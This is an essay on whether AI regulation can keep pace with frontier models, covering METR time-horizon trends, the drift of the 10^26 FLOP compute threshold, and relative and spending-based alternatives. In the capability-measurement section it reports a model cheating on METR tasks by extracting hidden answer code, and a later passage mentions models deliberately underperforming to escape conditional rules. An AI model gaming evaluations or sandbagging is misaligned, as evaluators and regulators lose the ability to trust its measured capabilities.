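# Can regulation keep up with frontier AI? The pacing problem, slow rulemaking and ways to keep the law current

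## The objection that law cannot keep up, and what it assumes

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Scholars have said this about genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, and it is now a common objection to regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. On this view, any definition, threshold or testing duty that a legislature writes will be out of date before it takes effect, and a new AI agency would spend its time on models that developers have already replaced.

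A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and usually only the legislature can change it. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an executive body issues under a power granted by statute. In the United States, the usual route is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them in a final rule. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or what it recommends. It is not binding in the way a rule is, and the agency can rewrite it quickly. A compute threshold is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps a computer performs) used to train a model above which a law applies to that model. Legislators use it as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure.

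### The argument and its origins

Written out in full, the objection looks like this:

1. The capabilities of frontier models change substantially within months.
2. Statutes and agency rules take years to write and bring into force.
3. A rule written for one generation of models fits the next one badly.
4. Correcting a rule takes about as long as making it did.
5. So a regulator will always be policing old models.

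The objection that law cannot keep up assumes that flawed rules are slow to correct, though objectors usually leave this unstated. The argument fails without this assumption, because a rule that starts out wrong but takes a month to fix is only a nuisance. Most proposals for keeping AI law current try to make corrections faster.

The worry that law cannot keep up is much older than today's AI models. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time the bad ones appear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma is mostly about knowledge, since even a legislature that could pass a statute overnight would not know what to put in it at the early stage.

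In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes wrote that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally, and he was mostly cheerful about it. Gary Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, did not share his cheerfulness. Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) attributes the gap to gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts. As a result, it argues, obsolete frameworks still govern some problems while others get no meaningful oversight. Marchant concluded that law needs new tools. He did not infer, as some people now do, that the gap is a reason to leave AI alone.

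Ossification, which appears in Marchant's list, is a separate idea from the pacing problem, though the two are often combined. It is the slowing of agency rulemaking as procedures, required analysis and court review accumulate, making rules harder to create and change. The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law, and ossification explains why law is slow. If the cause is steps that legislatures and courts have added, they could remove some of those steps or exempt certain decisions from them. Downes's version of the pacing problem treats the gap as a feature of modern life, which leaves lawmakers with much less they can do about it.

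### How fast frontier models change

The most cited evidence of how fast AI is advancing is a chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs a model about eight times on each task, times humans on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

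METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a 180-fold rise in just under three years. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months old.

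Suppose a law takes two years from its introduction until it first binds anyone. In that time, the horizon grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and sixty-four-fold if it doubles every four.

These multiples are less certain than they look. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few harder ones to set an upper bound on its ability. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its revised suite held relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The problem got worse in June, when METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6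 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities bearing on AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. But progress is uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. So the claim that capability changes within months is well supported for programming and other work with checkable answers, but less so for work that depends on judgment.

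### Whether faster models make rules obsolete

None of this yet shows that a rule will fit poorly. In 2001, David Friedman distinguished three ways technology affects law. It can change the cost of breaking or enforcing a rule, the facts that justified the rule, or the facts that the rule's concepts took for granted, until those concepts mean very little. Critics of AI legislation mostly have the third effect in mind, and the EU AI Act is a good example of it.

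By Anton Leicht's account in his mid-2025 essay *A Moving Target*, the drafters of the Act first aimed at deployed systems, such as tools for particular uses. When general-purpose models became the centre of the field, the drafters added a late provision with compute thresholds and duties before release. Developers then began to get their gains from inference, the computation a model uses while answering, and to release models in small, frequent steps. The new provision did not fit these changes well either. Leicht thinks that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would by then have struggled to classify the frontier with its compute thresholds.

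The same Act also provides evidence for the other side. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for outside evaluators and common safety standards across the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, replied that much of this had been EU law for general-purpose models with systemic risk since August 2025: adversarial testing, assessment and mitigation of serious risks, security for the model, and prompt reporting of incidents. A duty to report a serious incident does not depend on how a developer trained the model, but the test that decides which models and companies owe that duty tends to become outdated. An outdated compute threshold is therefore a problem with the law's scope, and does not show that the obligations are outdated too.

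The claim that government needs years is also too strong. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to hold back part of its GPT-5.6 release and limit access by tier because officials found capabilities in the model like those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's. Officials can evidently respond to a particular model within its commercial life when they already have the power to do so. They may still use that power badly, and acting this quickly leaves little time for anyone outside government to object.

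### Noticing, deciding, applying

"Slow law" covers three different delays, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Officials first have to notice that models have changed in a way that matters, and Leicht explains why this is hard. Watching where developers send their computing power is an unreliable guide, because the same chips serve almost any purpose, and nobody could have foreseen the turn to reasoning models from public information about data centres. Statistics on jobs, growth or safety may show the effects of a sudden jump in capability only after the damage is done. Reporting duties and independent evaluations shorten this delay, and hiring does too. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues that regulators of new technology need better technical capacity and, most of all, skilled people.

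Gridlock and ossification delay the next step, which is deciding on a response. Delegated updating, in which a legislature empowers an executive body to change a threshold or definition, shortens this delay because the full legislature does not have to act. A sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, at least forces the question onto the agenda. An annual review required by statute helps officials notice that the law is out of date, but it does not speed up the decision if the reviewer can only send a report to a divided legislature.

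Finally, the decision has to reach the companies. Start dates, transition periods and drafting guidance all add time after the political argument is over. Regulators can save some of that time by agreeing in advance which changes need no new approval.

An agency can in principle help with all three, so supporters of an AI regulator start from the same facts as its opponents. If models change every few months, a statute with a fixed number in it works poorly, and a permanent agency with staff and the power to change the number looks better. The objection to an agency is strongest where it would have to put every change through the same procedures that made the original rule slow.

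### What people conclude from the gap

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long written on the pacing problem, sees it as a reason to move away from binding rules. He is a leading advocate of permissionless innovation, the view that people should be able to launch new technologies without prior approval and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. With Jennifer Skees and Ryan Hagemann, he argued that the gap between technology and law is the main reason governments are moving from hard law toward soft law, which includes standards, codes of conduct and other expectations without legal force. He complains that scholars who want to govern technologies "upstream", before they spread, rarely offer a detailed plan. He also concedes that governments gain power from new technology, so the gap does not always lead to less regulation.

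*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that, however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it". Its reasons are that technological forecasts are unreliable and that acting early has hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, where an industry comes to steer its own regulator. These reasons for restraint would apply even if Congress could legislate in a week, so faster lawmaking does not answer them. People who rely on them are not really objecting to the law's pace.

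Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough about the form advanced AI will take to write comprehensive regulation, and he admits he could not say what an ideal law would contain. He considers two ways around the problem. The first is to pass rules that do not depend on the technical details, such as reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside evaluations, which he thinks are worth having but too small for the stakes. The second is to pass conditional rules, which take effect only when a model meets some technical test. These depend on the quality of the test. A vague condition leaves companies unsure when the rules apply, and developers can game a precise one by training toward it or by having a capable model underperform. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol gives the worry about gaming some support, although the cheating in that case raised the score, and a company trying to escape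 regulation would want to lower it. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing on the day it passes. He still rejects a moratorium on state AI laws, because governments might have to act at short notice.

The California working group on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, treats keeping the law current as a design problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and calls for mechanisms that let policymakers change the number and, where needed, replace the metric. Raising a FLOP figure is clerical work once someone has the authority. Replacing the metric is harder, because moving from FLOP to, say, the number of users brings a different set of companies under the law.

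Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar who has written about law and technological change since the 2000s, questions whether "technology" is the right thing to regulate. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* uses the word for any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends human capability, which gives a regulator little guidance. Kaminski (2023) observes that people who say "technology" almost always mean its social adoption and uses. If the law targets the use, much of the pacing problem goes away. A ban on fraud, for example, covers fraud committed with next year's model without amendment. This approach works less well for the dangers that frontier laws mostly address. A law against releasing a pathogen covers someone who had a model's help, but it applies after the fact, and the case for testing models before release is that acting afterwards may be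 too late.

Amodei accepts nearly every premise of the objection but still favours binding rules. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cites Collingridge and grants that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress may need to act. He says legislation in 2023 and 2024 would probably have created pointless compliance work and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now considers the risks visible, above all in cybersecurity, and wants mandatory third-party testing for models above a compute threshold and a government power to block dangerous releases. Amodei runs a company that such a law would bind and might also protect from smaller rivals, so readers can discount his view accordingly. Still, his sequence of disclosure first and binding duties once the evidence is in directly answers Collingridge, provided that the second step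 does not itself take years.

### Slowing the models instead

All these positions take the speed of AI as given. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they wanted mechanisms for later use and did not ask for a slowdown now. They turned to government because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab can risk slowing down alone.

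Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and argued that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, turned this proposal into principles for legislation while rejecting a full pause. One is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a much more capable model to build its successors. Another would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set those thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposed no figures for them. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a longer lag, with companies allowed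 to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Slowing AI development has opponents on several sides. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that delay could deprive people of new cures and other benefits, though they favour preparing for a slowdown. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Representative Greg Casar wants an outright ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a Chinese state newspaper that called the plan by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, an attempt to preserve American dominance.

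A mandatory slowdown also needs a law, so it faces the same delay it is supposed to solve. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, concedes that legislation takes time and wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues, however, think the US government could impose some form of pacing with very little setup. Once in force, a waiting period counted in days would stay relevant longer than a fixed FLOP threshold, because each new model would be compared with the one before it. But somebody would still have to judge whether a new model is "much more capable" than the last, and Kinniment and colleagues found that kind of measurement increasingly hard to make.

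## How a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and what could replace it

Most American laws and bills on frontier models set their compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order targeted models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It directed the Commerce Department to set and keep updating technical conditions based on this description. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that until the department did so, the order's reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if its training data were mainly biological sequences.

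The 10^26 threshold began as a placeholder and wasn't based on an experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that nothing in the machine learning literature suggests that models trained with that much compute are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. California's SB 1047 borrowed the figure in 2024, and most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

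The Biden administration copied the order's threshold into the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule, before President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the same number also appears in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois and in a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act. The EU set its threshold ten times lower.

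### How many models are above the line

When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25, so the threshold was nearly five times the compute of the leading model at the time. The first model above the threshold in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, released in February 2025, sixteen months after the order.

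The models that followed are hard to count. Epoch's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25, and only two of them, Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have a figure above 10^26. Epoch calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below the legal threshold of 10^26. Several leading models of the period, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. If a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

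Even the count of two is uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) also reported two public models above 10^26, citing Epoch's data as of April 2025. But Claude Opus 4 came out in May, so the two counts cannot refer to the same pair, and at least one estimate must have changed in between. Epoch AI has since named Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. At least three models therefore have published estimates above the threshold, and any figure for today has to come from forecasts.

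Two forecasts from spring 2025 reach similar answers with different methods. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median estimate. They assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, 47 a year later and 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) started from the largest training run and the number of models likely to come close to it. Its median forecast is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure drops to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if investment surges and spreads across many developers.

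The forecasts of 24 and 30 are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but Kumar and Manning used Epoch's database, so both forecasts share its gaps. A law might also cover a different number of models than either forecast counts. Epoch treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but a regulator might count them separately. Kumar and Manning warn that some models in their count will never reach the American or European market, while companies that modify someone else's model could add to the number a law covers.

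How the number of models above a threshold grows matters more to the objection that law cannot keep up than the count in any one year. Kumar and Manning project that each year will add more models above a fixed compute threshold than the year before. A threshold that covered no models in 2023 and two or three in 2025 could cover dozens by the end of 2027. An agency that hired based on the early numbers would be understaffed within a few years, even if every model covered deserved its attention.

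### The arithmetic of drift

Meanwhile the models just below the line are getting better. Algorithmic efficiency is progress that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, through better architectures, better training methods or better use of data. Suppose it improves by a factor g each year. If a capability takes C0 FLOP today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

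At g = 3, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 needed about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. At g = 6, it needed about 4.6 × 10^23, so a developer could train a model as capable as those the order was meant to cover with less than 1/200 of the threshold compute.

The same formula says how often somebody must revise the number. If the law is to stay within a factor k of the compute that the chosen capability really takes, the longest gap between revisions is

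ln k / ln g years

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Compute after three years for what once took 10^26 | Revision interval to stay within a factor of 2 | Revision interval to stay within a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 14 months | 47 months |
| 2.5 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 9 months | 30 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 8 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5 months | 15 months |

Nobody knows g precisely. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. Ho and colleagues, writing for Epoch in 2024, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which puts g between 1.8 and 5.3. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a far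 larger figure from an October 2024 lecture, in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown likened the company's new reasoning method to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. But that method works by using more compute on each answer, so it is a different kind of gain from the one in the formula.

A legislature could avoid repeated revisions by writing a falling threshold into the statute, so that the number drops by a factor of three every year without further approval. The wide range of estimates for g makes it hard to choose the right rate. If the true g were 2, the threshold would be more than three times too low after three years, and if it were 6, eight times too high. The schedule would still be more accurate than a fixed threshold, which at g = 3 would be wrong by a factor of 27 over the same period. It would need occasional checking against the evidence, which the statute can require.

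How often a threshold must be revised depends mostly on how much error the law can tolerate. At g = 3, a threshold that only needs to be right within a factor of ten must change about every two years, which a competent agency could manage and perhaps a legislature could too. Staying within a factor of two requires a change every seven or eight months, and no legislature amends statutes that often. If a law takes two years to take effect, its threshold is already off by a factor of nine when it does.

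### Raising the number or lowering it

The threshold should fall over time if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of capability. But many legislators want to regulate only a handful of leading companies, and for that the threshold should rise, because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

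The two purposes already require very different thresholds. Keeping the order's threshold as far above Grok 4 as it once was above GPT-4 would mean raising it to about 2.4 × 10^27. Keeping it at the level of capability that 10^26 produced in October 2023 would mean lowering it to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026, if g is 3. The first number is more than six hundred times the second. A threshold left at 10^26 covers too many models for people who want to regulate only the leaders, and too few for people who worry about what a model can do.

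Amendments to California's SB 1047 shifted it from guarding against covering too few models to guarding against covering too many. The version the Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. Bullock and colleagues describe the second test as an attempt at future-proofing, since it would have caught capable models trained with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced that test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, so a model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered. The final text let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million could change only by a new statute.

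Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out reasons to raise a threshold and reasons to lower it, and some developments support both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a model then needs less compute to reach the same dangerous capability. But they also bring that capability within reach of startups and academics, whose compliance costs are a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips let more developers afford to train a model with a given amount of compute, but they don't change how dangerous that model is. Raising the threshold because more developers can afford to reach it reduces paperwork for everyone but, as Heim and Koessler say, accepts more risk for society.

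A threshold aimed at danger also doesn't have to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler treat g as the upper limit on how fast it should fall. If defenders use AI to find software flaws faster than attackers do, or hospitals and power grids become harder to disrupt, a model of a given capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise. It can also rise if research shows that the models it covers are harmless. The regulator has to judge these changes itself, because an index of algorithmic progress doesn't measure them. Setting a compute threshold is also partly a political choice about whom to burden, and no updating procedure removes that choice. An agency that is given the power to change the threshold but not told its purpose will have to decide that purpose itself.

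### What a count of training operations misses

The drift formula is based on a loose but regular relation between compute and capability. That relation has become less regular since 2024, for several separate reasons.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, which Ball and Ramakrishnan place shortly after the governor's veto of SB 1047. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4. Instead, OpenAI taught o1 to reason before it replies, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for the good ones. It did much better than its rivals at mathematics and programming. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models on such problems, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full o1 in those subjects.

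These models also improve when they use more compute for inference, which training thresholds don't include. A trained model that is modestly capable with little inference compute can be far more capable with a lot. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a system is less dangerous than one large model merely because each of its parts took less compute to train.

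Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado lists other methods with a similar effect, such as pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little. Two models with the same abilities can then fall under different rules because only one was distilled. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that language.

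A larger training run does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some AI experts suspect that xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. A compute threshold would still rank Grok 4 as the model most in need of scrutiny.

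Even counting the operations is getting complicated. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, used to take about 99% of the training budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that later stages now take 10 to 20%, and many observers expect that share to grow. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and this is 80% of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds a 10^26 threshold only if the law counts the later stages too. Heim and Koessler favour counting pretraining alone, because the known relationships between compute and performance apply to that stage and because other companies may fine-tune a model many times after its release. The EU's rules also count the compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data.

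Drafters must also decide how to treat a training run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or a model that keeps learning from its users. In the oddest of Ball and Ramakrishnan's cases, a model above the threshold discovers a much more efficient architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is covered because a covered model discovered its architecture, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. They can settle such questions, but different states may answer them differently, and companies have a reason to choose the accounting that keeps them under the threshold.

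A compute threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Bullock and colleagues warn that a definition that stacks proxies like this easily becomes detached from its purpose. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call the general failure "governance misspecification", where a rule stops working because the quantity it measures no longer tracks what the rule was meant to address. Technology can cause this, as with o1-mini, but so can the rule itself, because people who are judged by a measure start changing their behavior to influence it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

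### The case for keeping compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler know most of these weaknesses but still defend the threshold, only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The choice of safeguards would then depend partly on the results, and generally not on the compute figure alone. The developer should be able to drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

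Compute has advantages for this job that the alternatives lack. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small companies and universities without a separate exemption. Developers also have some reason not to evade the law by cutting training compute, since doing so usually produces a weaker model. Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same position. They treat the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and they want a mechanism for updating it.

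Using the threshold as a first filter deals well with over-inclusion but less well with under-inclusion. If crossing it leads only to a notification and some tests, a harmless model caught by mistake costs its developer some money and takes up some of the regulator's time. But nobody looks more closely at a model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler argued that unknown dangers are most likely to appear in models larger than any before, which a compute threshold does catch, and that efficiency gains arrive gradually enough for regulators to follow. They accepted that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but did not expect them to let a model skip several generations of scaling.

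They wrote before o1, and this is the part of their defence that later reasoning models weaken most. A filter that misses o1-mini fails at one of its purposes. Their framework does allow for a safety margin, so a regulator worried about later improvements can still set the threshold ten times lower than it otherwise would. That catches more of the capable small models but also many more harmless ones, which is tolerable only while the duties above the threshold stay light. Most of this defence no longer applies if lawmakers use the same threshold to trigger licensing or a power to block release.

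Heim and Koessler want someone to review the threshold at least every couple of months, and more often if algorithms or chips start to improve faster. No statute so far requires reviews that often. A review takes little work, and most would presumably lead to no change.

### A line that moves with the largest model

One way to avoid repeated decisions is to define the threshold relative to other models. Kumar and Manning sketch a version in which the regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. Any model trained during that quarter would have to meet the law's requirements if it was at least a tenth as large. Developers would know the threshold in advance for each quarter, and nobody would need to amend the law to update it.

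A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would help an agency by keeping its workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend, while the number above a fixed threshold keeps rising. A narrower band, within about a factor of three of the largest model, would cover 6 to 8. The uncertainty around these medians is large (6 to 35 models a year for the factor-of-ten rule) but does not grow much over time.

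On Epoch's figures, Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, and a new model the size of GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, would be covered. If one company then trained a model ten times the size of Grok 4, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26. The next model the size of Grok 3 or Claude Opus 4 would not be covered, although it could do everything that earlier models of that size could do and probably more. The developer least careful with its compute could therefore set the threshold for everyone else. A company planning a release just below the frontier would welcome a rival's enormous training run, because it could exempt the company's own model without making that model any safer.

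The regulator would also have to know which model is largest. Epoch's blank entries for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that it could not learn this from public sources, so companies would have to report on their models, including unreleased ones. Kumar and Manning themselves say that the appeal of a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. Position matters for unforeseen dangers, since nobody has experience with the largest model, but a model that can help with a known danger, such as making a biological weapon, can still do so after better models appear.

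Relative tests can compare models by performance instead of compute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks whether a model outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. These definitions depend on capability, however developers achieve it, so they would have covered o1-mini if its general scores were high enough. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown in benchmark scores could leave very few systems in scope, because last year's best would be nearly as good as this year's. They also acknowledge that a model trained on specialized data might be dangerous in one field while doing badly on general tests. They suggest adding separate tests for particular dangers,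 and they insist that somebody must be able to change whatever threshold a law adopts.

### Cost, revenue and research spending

Money is the other obvious thing to count. It comes in several forms, and they go out of date in different ways.

A cost floor like the $100 million in SB 1047 rises automatically when measured in FLOP, because computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, $100 million would buy four times as many operations after four years, and the law would stop covering models that had become cheap to train, without anyone amending it. This suits legislators who want to spare small developers. However, the floor does not account for better algorithms, and it makes under-inclusion worse because a model has to be expensive as well as large to be covered. SB 1047 also left the cost calculation to the developer's reasonable assessment, based on average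 market prices for cloud computing, which would have given a company close to the line an incentive to estimate low.

Revenue is easier to audit. California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. But revenue measures a company's sales and may be a poor guide to what it is building. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale could train the most capable model in the world and stay below a revenue threshold for years. As the AI market grows, a fixed threshold will also cover more companies, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

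Ball and Ramakrishnan make the fullest case for basing regulation on spending. Ramakrishnan is at Yale, and Ball joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper. They would apply frontier regulation to companies rather than models, arguing that companies change more slowly. Their sample text covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the text as an illustration and leave the amount open.

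Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI regulation with the regulation of medicine and finance. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and barely changes afterwards. They supervise banks largely as institutions, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are much more like banks. Some of the dangers have little to do with any particular model: a company may let a foreign government steal a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or use a powerful system internally without adequate controls. Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. The company can report at regular intervals on any significant capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has discovered, and report major decisions in between.

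Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the $1 billion figure to last longer than 10^26, and they are probably right about the list of companies. In mid-2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, and an official without technical training can follow changes in a list that short. The dollar amount is less likely to last. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast found that investment in the hardware for the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, a company's spending would rise from $100 million to $1 billion in just over two years. A fixed spending threshold will therefore start to cover second-rank developers, much as a fixed compute threshold does, though it will not miss the leaders merely because they found a better algorithm.

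Gaming the limit is a smaller worry here. A developer might divide its research among subsidiaries so that none reaches the limit, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with that tactic and can treat companies under common control as one. It would also be hard to hide with so few companies involved. The definition of covered research may cause more disputes. A company that spends heavily on advertising software, robotics and language models would have to say how much of its budget goes toward systems with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", in the words of the sample text, and its lawyers would argue for a low figure.

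A spending test would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier, regulating large companies will not be enough, and that they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal gives up some coverage in exchange for a trigger that rarely needs updating. As a compromise, they suggest that a law could cover companies that meet either a compute test or a spending test, or only those that meet both, and then regulate the whole company. If meeting either test were enough, the law would still cover a $300 million company that trained a model above 10^26 operations, but not one that reached the same capability through distillation.

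### Testing for capability, and who would keep the definition

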